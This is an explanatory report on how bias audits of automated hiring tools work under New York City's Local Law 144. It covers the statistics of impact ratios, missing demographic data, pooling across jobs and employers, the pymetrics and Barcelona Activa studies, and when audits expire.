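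These guidelines may not last. DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June opinion, found them unlawful but describes them as still in effect. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind parts of the guidelines from January 2027, according to the National Law Review, though other agencies could keep applying them. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed references to them from its regulations. Significance testing would probably continue without the guidelines, since even the June opinion accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

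### Many comparisons, few people

A full audit of a simple selection tool makes 20 comparisons: one for sex, six for race and 13 for the intersections. An auditor who tested all of them at the 5 percent level on an unbiased tool would expect about one false positive. The real number would tend to be higher, because the rule always compares groups with the one that has the highest rate, and that rate may be high by chance.

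The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence when testing more groups. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For the six comparisons in the race table, the threshold becomes 0.83 percent, and the p-value for the gap between Black and White applicants is slightly above it, at 0.87 percent. Someone who had planned from the start to compare only those two groups would not need the correction. The result is therefore good evidence, but weaker than a z of 2.6 would be if this were the only comparison.

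The z-test also relies on an approximation that is unreliable for very small groups. In the rule's scoring example, 3 of 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 75 percent in the two highest-scoring groups, Hispanic men (12 of 16) and Native Hawaiian men (3 of 4). The ratio for Asian women is 0.33 against either group. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers because it works from every possible arrangement of the results, puts the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at 2 percent against the Hispanic men and 12 percent against the Native Hawaiian men.

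Statistical significance appears once in the rule. An employer may use test data if it has too little historical data for "a statistically significant bias audit", a phrase the Department never defined. Taken literally, the phrase makes little sense, because significance is a property of a difference, and a fair tool should usually show no significant difference however much data the auditor has. The Department presumably meant enough data to detect a disparity if there is one. In its examples, six months of one agency's data is too little and three years of one employer's data is enough, but it doesn't give the number of applicants in either case. Its scoring example is a complete audit of 168 people, with two groups of four people each.

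### Leaving out groups under 2 percent

The rule lets auditors deal with small groups by omitting the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but they must still report the category's size and rate.

In the résumé example, 2 percent is about 51 people. The auditor could omit the ratios for Native American applicants from the race table and for Native American men, Native American women and Native Hawaiian women from the intersectional table. The 0.79 for Native American women is the only ratio below 0.8 in the example, so the published tables would show no failures. A reader could still calculate the 0.79 by dividing 41.2 percent by 52.2 percent.

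In practice, the exclusion mostly affects Indigenous people. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits often gave no impact ratio for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders or for Native Americans and Alaska Natives. In the earlier search by Wright and colleagues, 20 percent of the 386 ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compared the threshold with census figures for New York City. If applicants mirrored the city's population, six of the 14 intersectional categories would fall below 2 percent: men and women who are Native American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or of two or more races. Their table counts about 253,000 people in those categories. Applicants don't mirror the city exactly, and many audits use data from elsewhere, but the comparison shows how many people an auditor could leave out.

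Auditors who use the exception typically explain that the group's share is too small for meaningful analysis. That is reasonable for a group of 17 people. Readers can conclude almost nothing about the tool from an interval of 0.44 to 1.40, and a ratio of 0.79 published without the interval could cause needless alarm. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exception. They argue that the groups left out are often the most vulnerable to algorithmic bias, and that the exception undermines a law meant to protect them. But they also want audits to use only the last 12 months of data, from hiring relevant to New York, which would make the small groups even smaller.

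The 2 percent rule is weak because it is based on a group's share of the data, while reliability depends mainly on the number of people. The groups of four in the scoring example each make up 2.4 percent of the sample, so the auditor has to calculate their ratios. In a dataset as large as the pymetrics study's 4.2 million applications, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group with more than 80,000 applications. The exception also doesn't protect anyone's privacy, because the summary must still give the group's size and rate.

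A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum share. Better still, auditors could publish every ratio with its confidence interval, so that readers could see which ones are too uncertain to use. Even when a ratio is too uncertain, the counts are valuable because researchers can add them up across audits and find patterns that no single audit would reveal. Ten audits with the same results as the rule's example would contain 170 Native American women, 70 of whom advanced, and z would be 2.8.

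### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Employers generally rely on applicants to state their race and sex, and many applicants don't. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits lacked this information for some applicants. The rule leaves those people out of every rate and ratio.

This doesn't distort the ratios if, within each group, people who withheld their details advanced at the same rate as people who gave them. But an auditor can't check this without knowing which group the people who withheld their details belong to. Gerchick and colleagues therefore asked how much the missing details could change the ratios.

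Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* further applicants are of unknown race. The group's lowest possible selection rate is s/(a + x), if all of the further applicants belong to it and none was selected, and its highest is (s + x)/(a + x), if all of them belong to it and every one was selected. Dividing both rates by the rate of the most selected group, which the researchers hold fixed, gives a lower and an upper bound for the impact ratio.

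The rule's résumé example has 250 people of unknown sex or race, about 9 percent of everyone the tool assessed. For Black applicants, the bounds are:

- lower: 170/(390 + 250) = 0.266, and 0.266/0.517 = 0.51
- upper: (170 + 250)/(390 + 250) = 0.656, and 0.656/0.517 = 1.27

The true selection rate for Black applicants, whose published ratio is 0.84, could therefore be anywhere from about half the White rate to well above it. At the upper end, Black applicants would become the comparator with a ratio of 1, and the ratio for White applicants would fall to 0.79. For Native American women, the bounds are 0.05 and 1.84, a range too wide to be informative. If there were as many unknown applicants as known ones, the range for Black applicants would be 0.11 to 1.79. Several published audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones, which makes their ratios even more uncertain.

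Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds don't narrow as the number of applicants grows if the share of unknown applicants stays the same. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the confidence interval for the Black applicants' ratio would narrow from 0.74–0.96 to 0.81–0.88. If the number of unknown applicants also grew tenfold, the bounds would still be 0.51 and 1.27. A very large dataset can therefore give a narrow confidence interval around a ratio that is badly wrong because of missing data.

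### How seriously to take the bounds

In the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 percent of impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. That figure fell to 28 percent when Gerchick and colleagues made a milder assumption, that the missing people have the same demographic mix as the known ones. In the résumé example, this assumption would make about 38 of the 250 Black and narrow the bounds to 0.77 and 0.94.

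Both percentages include every ratio that could be below 0.8 in the least favourable case, and even the milder version is calculated as if the tool had rejected every missing member of the group. Neither percentage therefore estimates how many tools actually fail the four-fifths rule.

The researchers call their bounds "demonstrative". The bounds assume that all the missing people come from one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. They chose this assumption because it was the least restrictive and easiest to explain, and because the alternatives led to the same broad conclusion. They also doubted the milder assumption that people who withhold their details have the same mix of groups as people who give them, because their reading of earlier research suggested this is seldom true.

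The ratio could fall outside these bounds, because the unknown applicants could change the comparator's rate too. If 172 of them were Black and advanced, and the other 78 were White and did not, the Black rate would be 1.29 times the White rate, slightly more than the upper bound of 1.27. The bounds are best read as a warning about how much an audit leaves uncertain, and treating the lower one as a finding would be unfair to an employer.

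### Narrowing the range

The easiest improvement is to publish how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate rates and ratios for this group, which they could then use to tighten the bounds. Suppose that 120 of the 250 advanced, about the same share as among everyone else. At worst for Black applicants, all 130 who were rejected were Black and none of the 120 who advanced were, which gives a ratio of 0.63. At best, the reverse is true and the ratio is 1.10. Publishing the number selected, which the auditor should already have, narrows the range by more than a third in this example.

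Auditors could also count unknown race and unknown sex separately. The rule's example combines them, although someone who gave their race but not their sex could still be counted in the race table. If only 50 of the 250 had withheld their race, the bounds for Black applicants would be 0.75 and 0.97, even if the auditor didn't know how many of the 50 advanced.

Researchers sometimes infer race from surnames and addresses. This can reduce the number of unknowns, but the errors vary by group and could create or hide a disparity. It also assigns a race to people who may have chosen not to disclose one.

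The most reliable remedy is for more applicants to answer the question, and federal policy may be making that less likely. The form that the EEOC voted to abolish covers employees, as Hsu reports, so abolishing it does not directly stop employers from asking applicants. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that employers may still need race and sex data under some state laws and the Uniform Guidelines. If the guidelines are also abolished, some employers will have one less reason to ask. Local Law 144 would not make up for this, because it requires auditors to report the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown but sets no limit on it.

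## What data and which jobs does an audit cover?

An impact ratio describes only the people in the auditor's data, who may never have applied to the employer that posts the audit. New York's rule distinguishes historical data, which come from real use of the tool, from test data, which are all other data.

Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, historical data are the default. They can come from one employer or be pooled from several that use the same tool. An employer may rely on other employers' data only if it has given the auditor its own or has never used the tool. It may rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule's three worked examples come out like this:

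| Employer's history with the tool | Its own data alone | Pooled data, having supplied its own | Other employers' data alone | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used it | Has none | Has none | Yes | Yes |
| Six months, too little data | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three years, enough data | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The rule doesn't say how much of the pooled data must come from the employer itself. In the examples, the employer only has to provide its data to the auditor "for use and consideration". Suppose a vendor's other customers advanced 9,950 of 19,900 Black applicants, or 50 percent, and one employer advanced 20 of 100. Adding that employer's data lowers the pooled rate to 49.85 percent, so its audit would look almost the same if it had advanced half of its Black applicants too.

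DCWP confirms in its FAQ that the employers in a pool don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job. A bank that hires analysts could post an audit based almost entirely on applicants for warehouse work, as long as the same tool assessed all the applicants.

The FAQ leaves most other choices to the auditor. The auditor decides whether there is enough historical data, and may limit the data to one region or period, though the audit should explain why. The Department has set no requirements for test data, "to allow for flexibility and development of best practices". This freedom makes it easier to pick favourable data, a risk that Gerchick and colleagues call "discrimination-hacking".

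DCWP also lets employers that don't collect demographic data use test data, and it forbids auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex. An employer that never asks applicants about either has no usable historical data, however many people it has screened. It can therefore post audits based on test data every year, while an employer that does ask has to publish its real results, at least as part of a pool.

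### What the published audits used

Of the 44 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75 percent used historical data and 16 percent used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which type the other 9 percent used.

Some of the test data were close to worthless. At least one audit generated applicants' scores with `random.uniform`, a Python function that picks a random number between two limits. If the limits are the same for everyone, each group's scoring rate will be about 50 percent and the impact ratios will approach 1 as the sample grows. This would happen with any tool, because the tool has not scored anyone. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

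An auditor could use better test data, such as realistic applications that differ only in details that suggest sex or race. Running the real tool on these applications would show how it responds to those details, but not how the employer's actual applicants fare, since they also differ in other ways.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not work out how much of an audit's historical data came from the employer that posted the audit. In 62 percent of the 116 audits, they also struggled to identify the job for which the employer used the tool. The law allows this omission.

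The researchers also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results repeated without explanation. Some appeared in reports from different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that probably included results from the same analyses. Others appeared within a single report, where the auditor had applied several cut-offs to the same data and got the same rates for some groups. All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and all but one involved HireVue tools.

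Pooling is a plausible and lawful explanation for the duplicates, though the researchers could not establish the cause in every case. Duplicates can still mislead readers. A Pfizer applicant may think the figures describe hiring at Pfizer, when they may mostly describe people who applied elsewhere. Anyone who combines several audits to learn more about a small group may also count the same people repeatedly, for example by treating ten copies of an audit that covers 17 Native American women as data on 170.

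### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), written by the researchers behind the pymetrics study, asks readers to imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With some invented numbers, the two patterns cancel out exactly:

| Job | Black applicants who advance | White applicants who advance | Lowest impact ratio |
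|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 420 of 600 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.86 (White) |
| Finance | 120 of 400 (30%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 0.60 (Black) |
| Both, pooled | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.00 |

The pooled audit would show equal selection rates, even though Black applicants for the finance job advance at three-fifths the rate of White applicants. The tool's higher selection rate for warehouse applicants does not help someone who wants to work in finance.

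A group's pooled rate is the average of its rates for each job, weighted by the share of the group that applied for each one. This is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% for Black applicants and 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 50% = 54% for White applicants. The result therefore depends on which jobs each group applied for as well as on how the tool treated them. If each group had split evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rates would have been 50% and 55%, for a ratio of 0.91.

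Pooling jobs can hide a disparity even when the same group does worse in every job. Suppose the tool advances 60 percent of Black applicants and 70 percent of White applicants for a warehouse job, and 20 percent and 30 percent respectively for a finance job. If 750 of 1,000 Black applicants and 500 of 1,000 White applicants apply for the warehouse job, and the rest apply for the finance job, 500 people from each group advance. The pooled impact ratio is 1, even though the ratios for the two jobs are 0.86 and 0.67. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup weakens, disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined.

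Pooling jobs can also make a tool look biased when it treats both groups identically. Suppose a tool advances 60 percent of applicants for one job and 20 percent for another, whatever their race. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other apply for the easier job, the pooled rates are 52 and 28 percent. The ratio is 0.54, which would look like severe bias. Vendors therefore have reason to want figures for each job too.

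### What happened when researchers separated the jobs

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all using this one vendor. The researchers calculated recommendation rates for the whole dataset and for each position.

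They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant in a z-test. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Pooled rate | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | With adverse impact, uncorrected | With adverse impact, corrected | Group's applications that went to those positions |
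|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, but about one in ten of the positions tested had adverse impact against Black applicants. The last column uses the corrected counts.

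To correct for running hundreds of tests, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It ranks the results from strongest evidence to weakest. With *m* tests, the p-value threshold is 0.05/*m* for the strongest result, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on. The procedure accepts every result down to the last one that meets its threshold. On average, no more than 5 percent of the accepted results should be false alarms, or about four of the 82 positions. The researchers note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in enforcement, since an agency can investigate a single employer.

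The 10.6 percent is a share of the 772 positions that could be tested for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. The 25.9 percent is higher because the 82 positions were popular, with an average of about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with about 170 at most for the other positions tested. Some positions with fewer applications may have had equally low ratios that were not statistically significant.

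The 25.9 percent represents 39,986 applications, many of which the tool recommended, so it does not mean that a quarter of Black applicants lost a recommendation because of bias. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications, or about 7 percent of all applications from Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. The share of Black *applicants* who applied to such positions is 31 percent. Stanford HAI gives it as 26 percent, but that is the share of applications.

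Sex made much less difference. After correction, 17 positions, or 1.75 percent of those tested, had adverse impact against women, and one had adverse impact against men. But when the researchers combined race and sex, 44 percent of Black women's applications and 35 percent of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them.

Averages within groups of similar jobs still hid adverse impact in individual positions. Among computer and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants averaged 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, but 17 percent of the positions tested had adverse impact. For business and financial jobs, the figures were 0.83 and 14 percent. Architecture and engineering was the only group in which the averages for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8, and the average for Black applicants there came from just eight positions.

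### How far the pymetrics findings reach

About 60 percent of the applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could collect it. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer it. They expect their figures to understate the problem, because they could not count affected people who had withheld their race and could not test positions where too few applicants had stated it. This argument is sound for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because the missing applicants and untested positions may differ from the rest.

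The study also applies an American standard to a global dataset. Only 16 percent of applicants gave the United States as their country, 54 percent gave no country, and the most common city was London. US law may therefore not apply to some of the 82 positions.

The data end before New York began enforcing Local Law 144, and they cover one vendor whose games differ from résumé screening, so the 10.6 percent is not an estimate for hiring tools in general or for the models in use today. The study does show that a vendor's pooled figures can all pass while dozens of positions fail.

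The company had already published its own analysis, which pooled all applications and found no disparity that would prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got similar results when they pooled the data, so the dispute is about whether pooling is the right method. Sarah Bana told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected pymetrics' algorithms to be an example of best practice. She suggested that buyers who read about an audit "tend to take that finding at face value". Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

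The company deserves some credit for giving the researchers its data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block publication. It also tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected were designed to avoid adverse impact. One possible reason this wasn't enough is that applicants for a particular job can differ from the people on whom the company tested the model.

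### The case for pooling

A small employer may have too few applicants to learn anything from its own data. Suppose it advances 8 of 20 Black applicants and 20 of 40 White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.80, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 1.49. If 25 employers with the same results combine their data, the interval narrows to between 0.71 and 0.91, which is strong evidence of a disparity that none of them could have detected alone. Pooling also gives an employer that has never used the tool some evidence from real applicants, when it would otherwise have to rely on test data.

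Separating every job can also leave many positions untested. In the pymetrics study, the researchers had 4.2 million applications but could test only 44 percent of the positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. An audit that published only position-level results would have no such result for the rest.

The case for pooling employers' data is stronger when they use the same tool. If a vendor gives every customer the same scoring model, data from more customers will reveal more about it. But pymetrics trained models for individual clients and used 555 models across 1,746 positions, so pooling the results averages many different models. The rule requires historical data "of the AEDT" but doesn't address whether hundreds of custom models from one vendor count as one AEDT.

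Auditors can also pool data by comparing applicants within each job and then adding up the differences, which is the idea behind the standard Mantel-Haenszel method. In the warehouse and finance example, 66 percent of all warehouse applicants advance, so equal treatment would advance 396 of the 600 Black applicants. The tool advances 420, which is 24 more. In finance, 42 percent of all applicants advance, so equal treatment would advance 168 of the 400 Black applicants. The tool advances 120, which is 48 fewer. Across both jobs, the tool advances 24 fewer Black applicants than equal treatment would, while simple pooling shows no difference.

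A total like this still lets gains in one job offset losses in another, so it works best when the jobs show similar patterns. It would work well for the 25 small employers. For the warehouse and the bank, the auditor has enough data to report each job separately and no good reason to combine them.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. They add that this may contradict New York's guidance, since the rule's résumé example appears to merge data from several employers into one set of tables. An auditor can do both by adding results for each job to the pooled tables, but the rule doesn't require it. Pooling makes sense for small or new users of a tool, but the rule also allows it for an employer with three years of sufficient data, which needs it much less.

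### Rejection by many employers at once

When jobs share a vendor, the same people may fail everywhere they apply, and separate audits of each job would still miss this. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 percent of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. Among those who applied to ten, 4 percent were not recommended for any.

To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if each position decided independently. As a rough guide, the average position rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, and four independent decisions at that rate would all be rejections for about 3 percent of people. The researchers' benchmark uses the actual rejection rate at each position. For every number of applications they studied, applicants were rejected everywhere more often than the benchmark predicted.

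Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so similar models were likely to reach similar conclusions. In 42 cases, positions at different companies used the same model. Someone who applied to both positions within that period was bound to get the same result, though they might have expected a fresh assessment from each employer.

The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and got usable results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models. But in a simulation where people applied more widely to related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

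It is harder to show that the shared vendor caused this. Some people may be weaker candidates for the jobs they choose, and the researchers had no independent measure of quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be similarly appealing, which removed much of the variation in quality that would make rejections cluster among real applicants. The comparison therefore suggests a vendor effect but doesn't isolate it.

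### An audit of a whole hiring process

The tool is only one step in hiring, and people make decisions before and after it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process at Barcelona Activa, a public agency that matches job seekers with employers. She works at Eticas, the auditing firm, and the European Union funded the research project. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

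The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue.
5. The platform returns a list of matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews the shortlisted candidates and makes the final decision.

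Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among men and women, those shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93 for women. The shortlisting rates for different kinds of vacancy were less even:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
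| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

As with the pymetrics data, the overall figure did not show differences between jobs. Women did as well as men in the lowest-paid and part-time jobs and worse in the others. The analysts also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors.

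A comparison of men and women would miss two other findings. The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. The agency's process may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The 285 people recorded as non-binary or other had a shortlisting rate of 3.5 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for men, but their rate is only a rough estimate because the group is so small.

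The audit could not determine whether the disparities came from the vacancies, the platform, the analysts or differences between the candidates. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of which filters or keywords they used. The vendor did not share its matching logic with the agency or the auditor, and nobody recorded which candidates a search had left out. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, and gender was missing from 24 percent of records.

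Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind Local Law 144 requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. That would be true of an audit of final hires by sex alone, but New York's formula can also apply to shortlisting. In 2017, the shortlisting rate was about 18 percent, and the rate for men was about 6.5 percentage points higher than the rate for women, which implies an impact ratio of roughly 0.7 for women. An audit of that year's shortlists would probably have shown a problem. By 2022, the shortlisting rate was about 9 percent and the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points, so the ratio would have passed.

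Barcelona Activa's analysts search a database of registered job seekers who have not applied for the specific vacancies, so a New York agency that worked the same way would probably not need an audit.

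## How is an audit dated, and when is it out of date?

A published audit involves five dates, and New York expressly requires employers to publish only two of them:

| Date | Must the employer publish it? | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| When the auditor did the audit | Yes | Whether the one-year limit has passed |
| The period the data cover | Not expressly | How old the evidence is |
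| When the employer began using the tool | Yes, as the "distribution date" | Whether the audit came first |
| When the vendor released the audited version | No | Whether the audit concerns the software now in use |
| When the employer posted the report | No | Whether the employer published it before using the tool |

Under the New York City Administrative Code's *Requirements for automated employment decision tools*, employers must publish the "distribution date of the tool to which such audit applies". The Department's rule defines this as the date the employer began using the tool, though the term misleadingly suggests the date the vendor released it. An employer that began using a tool in 2021 can therefore keep giving a 2021 date after the vendor has replaced the model, unless the replacement counts as a new tool. The rule does not specify whether it does.

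The first-use date also helps readers judge whether the employer was entitled to use the data it did, such as test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not find this date in 86 percent of the 116 audits they collected. Some vendors posted audits of products they sell but do not use, so this figure is not a rate of violations. The rule lets an employer link to someone else's page, but that page must contain the first-use date as well as the results. A link to a vendor's general report is not enough, because a report that serves many employers cannot give a single first-use date.

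Employers must publish the date they start using a tool before they use it, so a new user has to announce a future date. The accounting firm PwC (2026) states that its audit was complete on May 21, 2026 and that it would start using the tool no earlier than June 17. The data run from June 1, 2025 to April 6, 2026, so every application in them predates PwC's use of the tool. PwC calls these "historic data", but under the rule's definitions they are test data. It is also unclear from the posting whether the new tool or an earlier process decided which applications passed. If an earlier process did, the ratios describe that process and not the tool. PwC does not concede that the tool is an AEDT.

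### The one-year limit

The New York City Administrative Code lets an employer use a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the previous year. Under DCWP's rule, an employer may not "use or continue to use" a tool if more than a year has passed since its latest audit. The rule settled an ambiguity in the Code, which an employer might have read as requiring only a single audit before first use.

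In one of the rule's examples, an employment agency has used a tool for six months and relies on an audit from ten months ago. If the audit was done on January 1, the agency started using the tool on May 1 and it is now November 1. To use the tool after the following January 1, the agency needs a new audit, even though it will have used the tool for only eight months. The year runs from the audit, so it includes the four months before the agency started using the tool.

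DCWP confirms in its FAQ that the year runs from the date the audit "was conducted", but an audit has several stages, and auditors don't all use the same one to date it. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers a model from the vendor Eightfold that scores how well a candidate fits a role. The summary, posted on the trading firm Jump Trading's website, is dated March 21, 2025, but the latest testing took place in February. That gap is harmless, but BABL AI's criteria accept an analysis from up to a year before the audit begins. If an employer then relied on the audit for another year, the calculations could be more than two years old before the audit expired.

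DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which Pfizer posted, gives July 5, 2023 as the date of the summary, not of the calculations. The file name contains a later date, August 14, but neither date shows when Pfizer posted the file. Counting the year from the day of the calculations would be stricter and harder to manipulate.

### Old data in a current audit

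New York does not limit the age of the data. The table shows how old the data in these three reports would be a year after the date on each report, when an employer could no longer rely on it:

| Report | Data period | Date on the report | One year later | Age of newest data by then | Age of oldest data by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI Consulting Group, HireVue | January 2021 to December 2022 | July 5, 2023 | July 5, 2024 | 18 months | 42 months |
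| BABL AI, Eightfold | January 2023 to December 2024 | March 21, 2025 | March 21, 2026 | 15 months | 39 months |
| PwC | June 2025 to April 2026 | May 21, 2026 | May 21, 2027 | 13 months | 24 months |

A candidate who took the HireVue assessment in early July 2024 could have found an audit that was still current, even though its data included no one who had applied in the previous 18 months.

A long data period can also hide a recent change. Suppose a tool advances 50 percent of both men and women for 21 months. The vendor then updates the model, and for the next three months the rate for women falls to 35 percent while the rate for men stays the same. If the same number of people apply each month, an audit of all 24 months would give women a selection rate of 48.1 percent and an impact ratio of 0.96, even though the ratio since the update is 0.70. An audit of only the last 12 months would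 still give a ratio of 0.93.

The Department's guidance does not discourage auditors from using all the data since a tool's launch. In its FAQ, the Department asks auditors to explain any limit on the data, such as using only the past year, but they don't have to explain using all of it.

Small employers have a good reason to use several years of data, because one year may contain too few applicants from some groups. Large vendors such as Eightfold have less excuse. Its audit includes about 21.5 million applications from people of known gender, or roughly 900,000 a month. Even the smallest racial group, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, made about 6,900 applications per quarter. The auditor could have published a table for each quarter so readers could see whether the ratios were changing.

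### What happened when the first audits expired

The one-year limit first applied to the published audits in 2024. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of their 25 reports from 2023, which they describe as "mixed adherence" to the yearly requirement. Some of the other 12 employers and vendors may not have broken any rule. The search ended in early November 2024, before a report from late 2023 would have needed a successor. Some employers may also have stopped using the tool, and the researchers may have missed some reports.

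Almost all the successors had the same auditor as before and the same type of data, historical or test. They differed in how recent the data were:

- The 2024 audit of HackerRank's plagiarism detector appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audit.
- The audit of RippleMatch's tool, which scores how well candidates fit a job, used more recent data.
- The audit of Paradox's tools combined newer data with older data.

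If an auditor repeats the same calculation on the same data, the new audit has a later date but no information about the year since the last one. The rule does not forbid this, so an employer could in principle base every annual audit on the same historical data for as long as it uses the tool.

Even with newer data, one year's audit is hard to compare with the next. The researchers found no version numbers or other details showing whether a tool had changed substantially between its two audits. A group's impact ratio could rise from 0.78 to 0.90 because the vendor improved the model, the applicants changed, different employers contributed data, or the auditor chose a different cut-off.

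Readers often cannot make the comparison because the new report has overwritten the old one at the same web address. A link in a complaint or news article then leads to different figures from those the writer saw. A vendor can also replace the report behind an employer's link without the employer doing anything. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that each new audit have its own address.

Employers must keep results posted for six months after they last use a tool, but this does little to stop them from replacing old results with new ones. The rule requires a summary of only the *most recent* audit and does not expressly require employers to keep earlier summaries while they still use the tool.

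Oddly, this means that audit figures can disappear sooner if an employer keeps using a tool than if it stops. Suppose an employer uses a tool to reject an applicant on February 15, 2026, and replaces last year's audit on March 1. From then on, the applicant can't find the figures that were current when they were rejected. If the employer had instead stopped using the tool on February 15, it would have had to leave those figures up until at least August 15.

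### What should trigger a new audit early?

New York's rule doesn't explicitly require an earlier audit when a tool changes. One could argue that a substantially new model is a different AEDT and needs its own audit before anyone uses it. The rule's phrase "a specific AEDT" supports this reading, but the rule doesn't specify how much a tool must change before it becomes a new one.

A new model version is the clearest reason to audit early, because it can change every applicant's score. But if each version counted as a new tool, it would have no historical data, so the employer could use test data instead. A vendor that updated its model often enough might never have to publish results from real use.

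A better first step would be to run the old and new versions on the same past applications. Suppose the old version would advance 50 percent of the men and 48 percent of the women, and the new one 50 percent and 39 percent. The impact ratio drops from 0.96 to 0.78, and because the applicants are the same, the drop must come from the new model. The vendor could do this before release and commission a full audit only if the results moved by more than a set amount. An audit of real applicants would still be needed afterward, because future applicants may differ from past ones.

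**A changed cut-off** can matter just as much, even if the software doesn't change. In the earlier example with normal curves, the ratio was 0.85 when half of all applicants advanced and 0.70 when only the top tenth did. The auditor already has the scores, so recalculating the ratio should take little work. But for a tool that only gives scores, the rule's formula uses the median whatever cut-off the employer chooses, so a new audit would show the change only if the auditor also reported the ratio at the real cut-off.

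**A new kind of job** is harder to deal with because there are no applicants to count at first. The employer could test the tool on applications for similar jobs, then audit the real results once enough people have applied. Changes in settings raise the same difficulty. Eightfold's customers can calibrate the model to the requirements of a job, but BABL AI reports that the audit tested it with no specific calibration. An employer that recalibrates the model for each vacancy may therefore be using settings the audit never covered, even on the day the audit is published.

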